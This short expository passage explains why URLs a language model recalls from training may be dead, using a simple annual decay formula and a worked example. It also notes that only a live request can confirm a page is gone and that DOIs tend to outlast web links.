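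Links that have died pose a different problem, because the model's memory of them may be perfect. If a share d of addresses stops working each year, the share still working after t years is:

(1 − d)ᵗ

If d is 5% and two years have passed, about 90% of the addresses still work, so a model that recalled 1,000 of them perfectly would give roughly 98 stale links. The real interval is often longer than the time since training, because a model may have learned an address from a ten-year-old blog post whose link was already dead when a crawler saved the page.

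Only a request to the website can show that a page has disappeared, and a system that makes such requests no longer relies on memory alone. References last longer than links because a paper still exists after its web page has moved, and its DOI should still lead to it if the model reproduces the DOI exactly.
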